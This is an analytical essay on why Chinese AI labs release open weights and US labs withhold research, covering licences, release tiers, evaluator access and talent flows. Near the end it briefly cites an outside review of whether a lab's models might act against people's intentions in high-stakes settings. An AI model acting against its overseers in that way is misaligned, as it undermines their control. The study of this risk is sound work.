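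Open weights can also make up for a shortage of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers, since other companies can run it on theirs. If a leader had enough capacity to serve its customers, releasing its weights would mostly send them to other companies.

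Followers can also save money by learning from one another. Exploration takes most of the compute, and Lambert argues that Chinese laboratories' thorough reports reduce this cost for the next company that tries the same idea. Suppose four laboratories each need $20 million for a final run and $80 million for exploration. If half of the exploration is the same for all four and they split it equally, each spends $20 million on the final run, $40 million on its own exploration and $10 million on the shared part, for a total of $70 million instead of $100 million.

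Each company could save still more by reading the others' reports and publishing nothing. The same temptation discouraged testing in the example of the two laboratories. Lambert calls the Chinese system far from perfect. Companies often turn open tools into better private versions, and he says no truly open recipe exists for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks such sharing is the main source of China's gains. Quartz (2026) quotes him as saying in August that American companies were "building in silos" and that Chinese companies might dominate the frontier by the end of this year or next. That had not happened by early December. His company depends on people sharing models, so he isn't a neutral observer.

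Jin and colleagues connect openness with American export controls. A Chinese developer that might lose access to foreign chips and services has good reason to prefer a model it can run and modify itself. To test this, they counted forks, the copies of a project that developers make to use or change it, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared fork counts in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which funded American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

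Around these events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group associated with China, and by 0.012 in the American group. The Chinese increase is much larger than the American one but still small, at about one extra fork per project every seven weeks.

A more serious weakness is that Jin and colleagues assigned forks to China or the United States by the hour of the day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese. If they used Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's records do, the "Chinese" group includes the European and Indian working days and the morning in New York. DeepSeek also released V3 in the same month as the last event, which would have made developers more interested in language models anyway. Jin and colleagues call their result an association and don't claim that the controls caused it. Forks also measure developers' use of open projects,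 but companies may have had other reasons for releasing them.

### Do open models improve through use?

Luong expects openness to strengthen Chinese AI through two feedback loops. In the first, a company releases a model, others adopt and improve it, and their improvements attract more users. ByteDance, for instance, adapted a small Qwen model to write video captions, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. In the second loop, factories and robot makers use cheap open models, and their use produces data for training better ones. Luong argues that export controls do little to stop the second loop, because small specialised models don't need the most advanced chips.

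Lambert is more doubtful about what users contribute. Users of open-source software find and fix bugs and add features, so they share the cost of maintaining the program. Open models have no comparable process, and the developer bears almost all the cost. If a company fine-tunes Qwen, it gets a different set of weights, which Alibaba can't simply merge into its next model as it could merge a bug fix into a program.

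Jin and colleagues found some evidence that outsiders improve open models. They examined 1,981 American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard, of which 189 were official releases and the rest modified versions. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones among small, medium and large models. But there were more than nine modified versions for every official model, so the best of them would probably score higher partly by luck or because their makers had tuned them to the tests. The advantage was smallest for large models, the ones that compete with the leaders.

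The evidence for Luong's second loop is thinner. In one of the paper's examples, AI inspection using camera data cut equipment repair rates at a Guangdong factory by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This helps the factory, but the loop works only if the data also improves later models. Luong reports that Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered" in 2025. Luong and Lambert agree more closely about laboratories, which build on one another's work.

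### Are Chinese laboratories starting to hold back?

If companies publish partly because they are behind, they should become more secretive as they catch up. Video generation fits this prediction. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 are among the world's competitive video models, and both are closed, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. The article also reports that Alibaba and Z.ai released several new language models in spring 2026 without their weights. It attributes these decisions to the need for revenue, which would give even a company that was still well behind a reason to close its models.

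In August, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max after keeping earlier Max models closed since January 2025, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. But the licence is stricter than those of earlier open Qwen models. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) describes a $50 million revenue threshold for businesses that sell competing model services or coding assistants. MiniMax has also changed its licence to require payment for commercial use. Wang considers such terms fair, because cloud companies could otherwise profit from a model without paying its developer.

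By autumn Wang Tiezhen was wondering whether open models had reached their darkest moment. In DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026), he gave three reasons: there were too many new models for any one to attract much attention, safety risks were making developers cautious, and closed models had become cheap enough to compete for the same users. He advised open-model companies to work out quickly how to make money.

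The Chinese government could also restrict releases. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that the government wants both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

DeepSeek published its own rules on 3 December, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the rules divide unreleased models into three tiers. A model less capable than the best open-weight models in one of these areas needs only the usual safety assessment. One that matches or beats them needs approval from a new ethics committee before DeepSeek releases its weights. If the model also reaches the frontier, DeepSeek must first show that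 the remaining risk is well below its limits, and the company won't release the weights if the risk is unacceptable.

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but under these rules the models closest to the frontier, from which American laboratories could learn the most, would be the hardest to release. However, the tiers govern the release of weights, so DeepSeek could keep such a model closed and still publish a paper on how it works.

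## What have leading labs stopped publishing, and what has it cost them?

The leading American laboratories began to hold back their methods more than three years before DeepSeek wrote its rules. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page paper, the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer-style model that learned to predict the next token from public and licensed data, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset or the training method.

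Even the technical result the paper presents is hard for a rival to use. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, to the losses of small models that had used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The prediction was accurate, so rivals know that a lab can forecast a large run's loss from small ones. But OpenAI didn't publish the values of a, b and c, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

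OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. The next day, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more dangerous. He said that almost all of OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for a very long time, and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong." Some observers suspected that OpenAI also feared lawsuits over copyrighted training text. Sutskever denied that this was why it hid the data, but didn't answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

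Google had begun restricting publication a month earlier, though the public didn't know yet. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, had for years run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, he told his staff to hold off sharing their work, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that researchers could publish only after Google had a chance to use the findings in its products.

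In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules further, based on accounts from seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the main findings. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper "for general use now". DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

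Some of this secrecy seems to have protected Google's reputation more than its methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to former researchers, DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A paper showing that Gemini fails at some task does little to help a follower build a better model, so the subsidy argument doesn't justify withholding it.

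By 2026, companies were also removing information from outsiders' reports about them. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive.

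The first large assessment followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

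Companies still publish AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and has since fallen by 14%, which would leave it at about 9.5%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences and found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, before GPT-4. Since then, company papers have documented their methods more thoroughly, possibly because companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them an edge. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of secrecy, because a company could publish many papers and still withhold the few that rivals want.

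### Which rivals does secrecy shut out?

The companies' stated reasons concern competitors in general. Google changed its policy after an American company had turned Google's transformer into a popular product. Sutskever talked about other companies, and Anthropic's "other AI developers" include OpenAI and Google as well as DeepSeek. Hassabis was referring to countries when he complained about freeloaders, but American laboratories compete mostly with one another for customers and staff, so keeping a new result secret usually shuts out domestic rivals first.

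A company that wants to beat its competitors and a government that wants its country to stay ahead would choose different policies. Suppose three American labs and one Chinese lab each make two advances a year, with no duplicates, and each advance multiplies its user's effective compute by 1.5. The Chinese lab publishes nothing, and advances spread only when a lab chooses to share them. The lead in the table is an American lab's effective compute divided by the Chinese lab's.

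| What the American laboratories do | Advances each can use | Advances the Chinese laboratory can use | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All publish | 6 | 8 | Falls to 44% of its former size |
| All withhold | 2 | 2 | None |
| Share only with one another | 6 | 2 | Grows 5.1-fold |
| One withholds, two publish | 6 for the one that withholds, 4 for the others | 6 | None for the one that withholds, a fall to 44% for the others |

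A government would prefer private sharing among the American laboratories. The companies have little reason to agree, because they would be giving their secrets to their closest competitors. Some of this knowledge already spreads when people move from one laboratory to another.

Each company also improves its position relative to the other two by withholding its advances, whatever they do, even though all three advance faster when everyone publishes. If all three publish, each multiplies its effective compute by 1.5⁶, or 11.4, over the year. If all three withhold, each multiplies it by only 2.25. But a company that withholds while the other two publish still gets all six advances, and it finishes with 2.25 times as much effective compute as each rival. A company that publishes while the others withhold receives none of their advances and falls behind each of them by the same factor.

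The example exaggerates what the companies lose through secrecy, because laboratories often make the same discoveries independently. An agreement to publish would also give the Chinese laboratory all six American advances on top of its own two. Export controls wouldn't change that, so a government worried about China might welcome the companies' secrecy even though it slows them down.

### Has secrecy slowed the leaders?

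Albergotti links the retreat from open research to slower progress, reasoning that fewer ideas now pass between companies. Hassabis's remarks about commercial pressure are more direct evidence of the retreat than of the slowdown. He also recalled a time when only a few dozen people worked on AI properly and most were good friends, but he didn't estimate how much the field had slowed.

Progress at the frontier has sped up since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Any slowdown from secrecy has therefore been too small to outweigh everything else. But companies have also spent far more on compute and begun to use AI in their own research, so they might have advanced even faster without secrecy.

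The size of the slowdown matters a lot to a leader deciding whether to withhold papers. In the simplified version of Gan's model, a 30% slowdown cancelled the benefit of halving diffusion. Nobody has measured the slowdown at any of these companies, so they are guessing at what they give up by withholding papers.

A secretive company also loses free help from outsiders. William Falcon, who created a popular open-source tool for training models, asked how researchers could suggest fixes for GPT-4 without knowing how it worked. Sutskever agreed that developers would learn more about their models if more people studied them. OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose. But when a company chooses who gets access, it may leave out someone who would have found a flaw.

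Publishing less also harms people outside the AI companies. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a company that makes AI for scientists, doubted that DeepMind would release something as important as AlphaFold so readily under its new rules. Biologists would be harmed most by that, and a lab that considers only its lead over rivals has no reason to take this harm into account.

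### Did the rules drive researchers away?

Publishing helps a laboratory recruit, so it could lose staff if it becomes secretive. The best figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 have left DeepMind.

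Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. Several facts make it hard to conclude that the rules caused the departures.

Over the past year, 25% of the people who left joined Anthropic and 14% joined OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, moved to OpenAI in June. Both companies also keep their main methods secret, so people who wanted to publish freely would have had little reason to choose them. Anthropic hired 22 people for every one it lost in 2025, so secrecy hasn't stopped it from attracting researchers.

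Staff gave many other reasons for leaving. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes large offers from rivals, shares in companies that were about to go public, frustration over a delayed model, 60-hour weeks and anger about military contracts. The employees quoted don't mention publication rules, but one former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products". The new rules were part of that change, so their effect is hard to separate from the effects of the wider shift.

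The quoted ratios begin in the second quarter of 2023, after Dean's instruction, so they don't show what hiring was like before Google became more secretive. The ratio also tends to be lower at an older, larger company. If 10% of staff leave each year, a laboratory with 500 employees loses 50 and one with 3,000 loses 300. If both hire 600 people, the ratios are 12 to 1 and 2 to 1, although employees are equally likely to leave either one. DeepMind has been growing much more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic, which probably explains part of the difference in their ratios.

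Even a small effect on departures could matter, however, because researchers who leave take unpublished findings with them. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together hired 60% of those who left DeepMind over the past year. If the embargo drove out even a few senior researchers, it may have given DeepMind's main competitors some of the knowledge it was meant to protect.

### What would partial secrecy deny a follower?

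A laboratory can also publish late, publish selectively, or show its evidence only to chosen outsiders.

How much a six-month delay like DeepMind's helps the leader depends on how soon followers would have found the method anyway. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in a little over four months without a paper describing the method, so publication after six months would have helped it little. For such a visible advance, an embargo protects the leader almost as well as permanent secrecy. It protects much less for a cheaper way of training models that leaves no trace in the product, because rivals who might otherwise take years to discover the method could read it after six months. Google's 2023 rule ties publication to use in products, so the delay has no fixed length.

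A lab can also publish an idea but withhold training details, such as the data mixture and the settings that work at full scale. Followers then know what to try but must pay for more experiments. If exploration is 90% of a model's cost, a follower who can skip nine-tenths of it pays 19% of the original cost. If missing details mean the follower can skip only half, that cost almost triples, to 55%. DeepSeek's R1 report omitted some details of this kind. Outsiders can still improve the published idea and share their improvements, which the leader can then read. The GPT-4 report withheld so much that outsiders had little to improve.

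Publishing safety research but not capability research would deny followers the methods that make models stronger. Anthropic's treatment of two METR reviews looks somewhat like this. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of whether its models might act against people's intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, the reviewers had seen only an internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal than the METR team that studied the speed of Anthropic's research.

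Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research. Anthropic developed constitutional AI to make its models harmless, but DeepSeek also found it useful for training V3. An assessment of how fast AI research is accelerating is safety work, but much of its evidence concerns capabilities. A lab that followed this policy strictly would have to withhold some safety papers too.

When laboratories give evaluators private access, followers learn almost none of the details, but the published conclusions can still be useful to them. Other laboratories could take METR's assessment, for example, as evidence that using AI in research is worthwhile. The arrangement also depends on the evaluators keeping secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that reviewers working inside their offices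 might take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having laboratory staff watch the reviewers and barring reviewers from working at two laboratories at once.

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators independence, but Reuters' sources say that until at least 5 October both sought strict control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details without seeking to approve whole reports, and lets reviewers disclose when it has made large cuts. If a company can remove whatever might help a rival, the public has to trust that it doesn't also remove what is merely embarrassing. DeepMind reportedly removed embarrassing material from some of its own papers.

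The US government has mostly let companies decide what to publish. American export rules generally exempt published research, so a company can post a paper without applying for a licence, even if Chinese laboratories will read it. Sending the same technical information privately to a laboratory in China may require a licence. Recent American measures have focused on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and on distillation.
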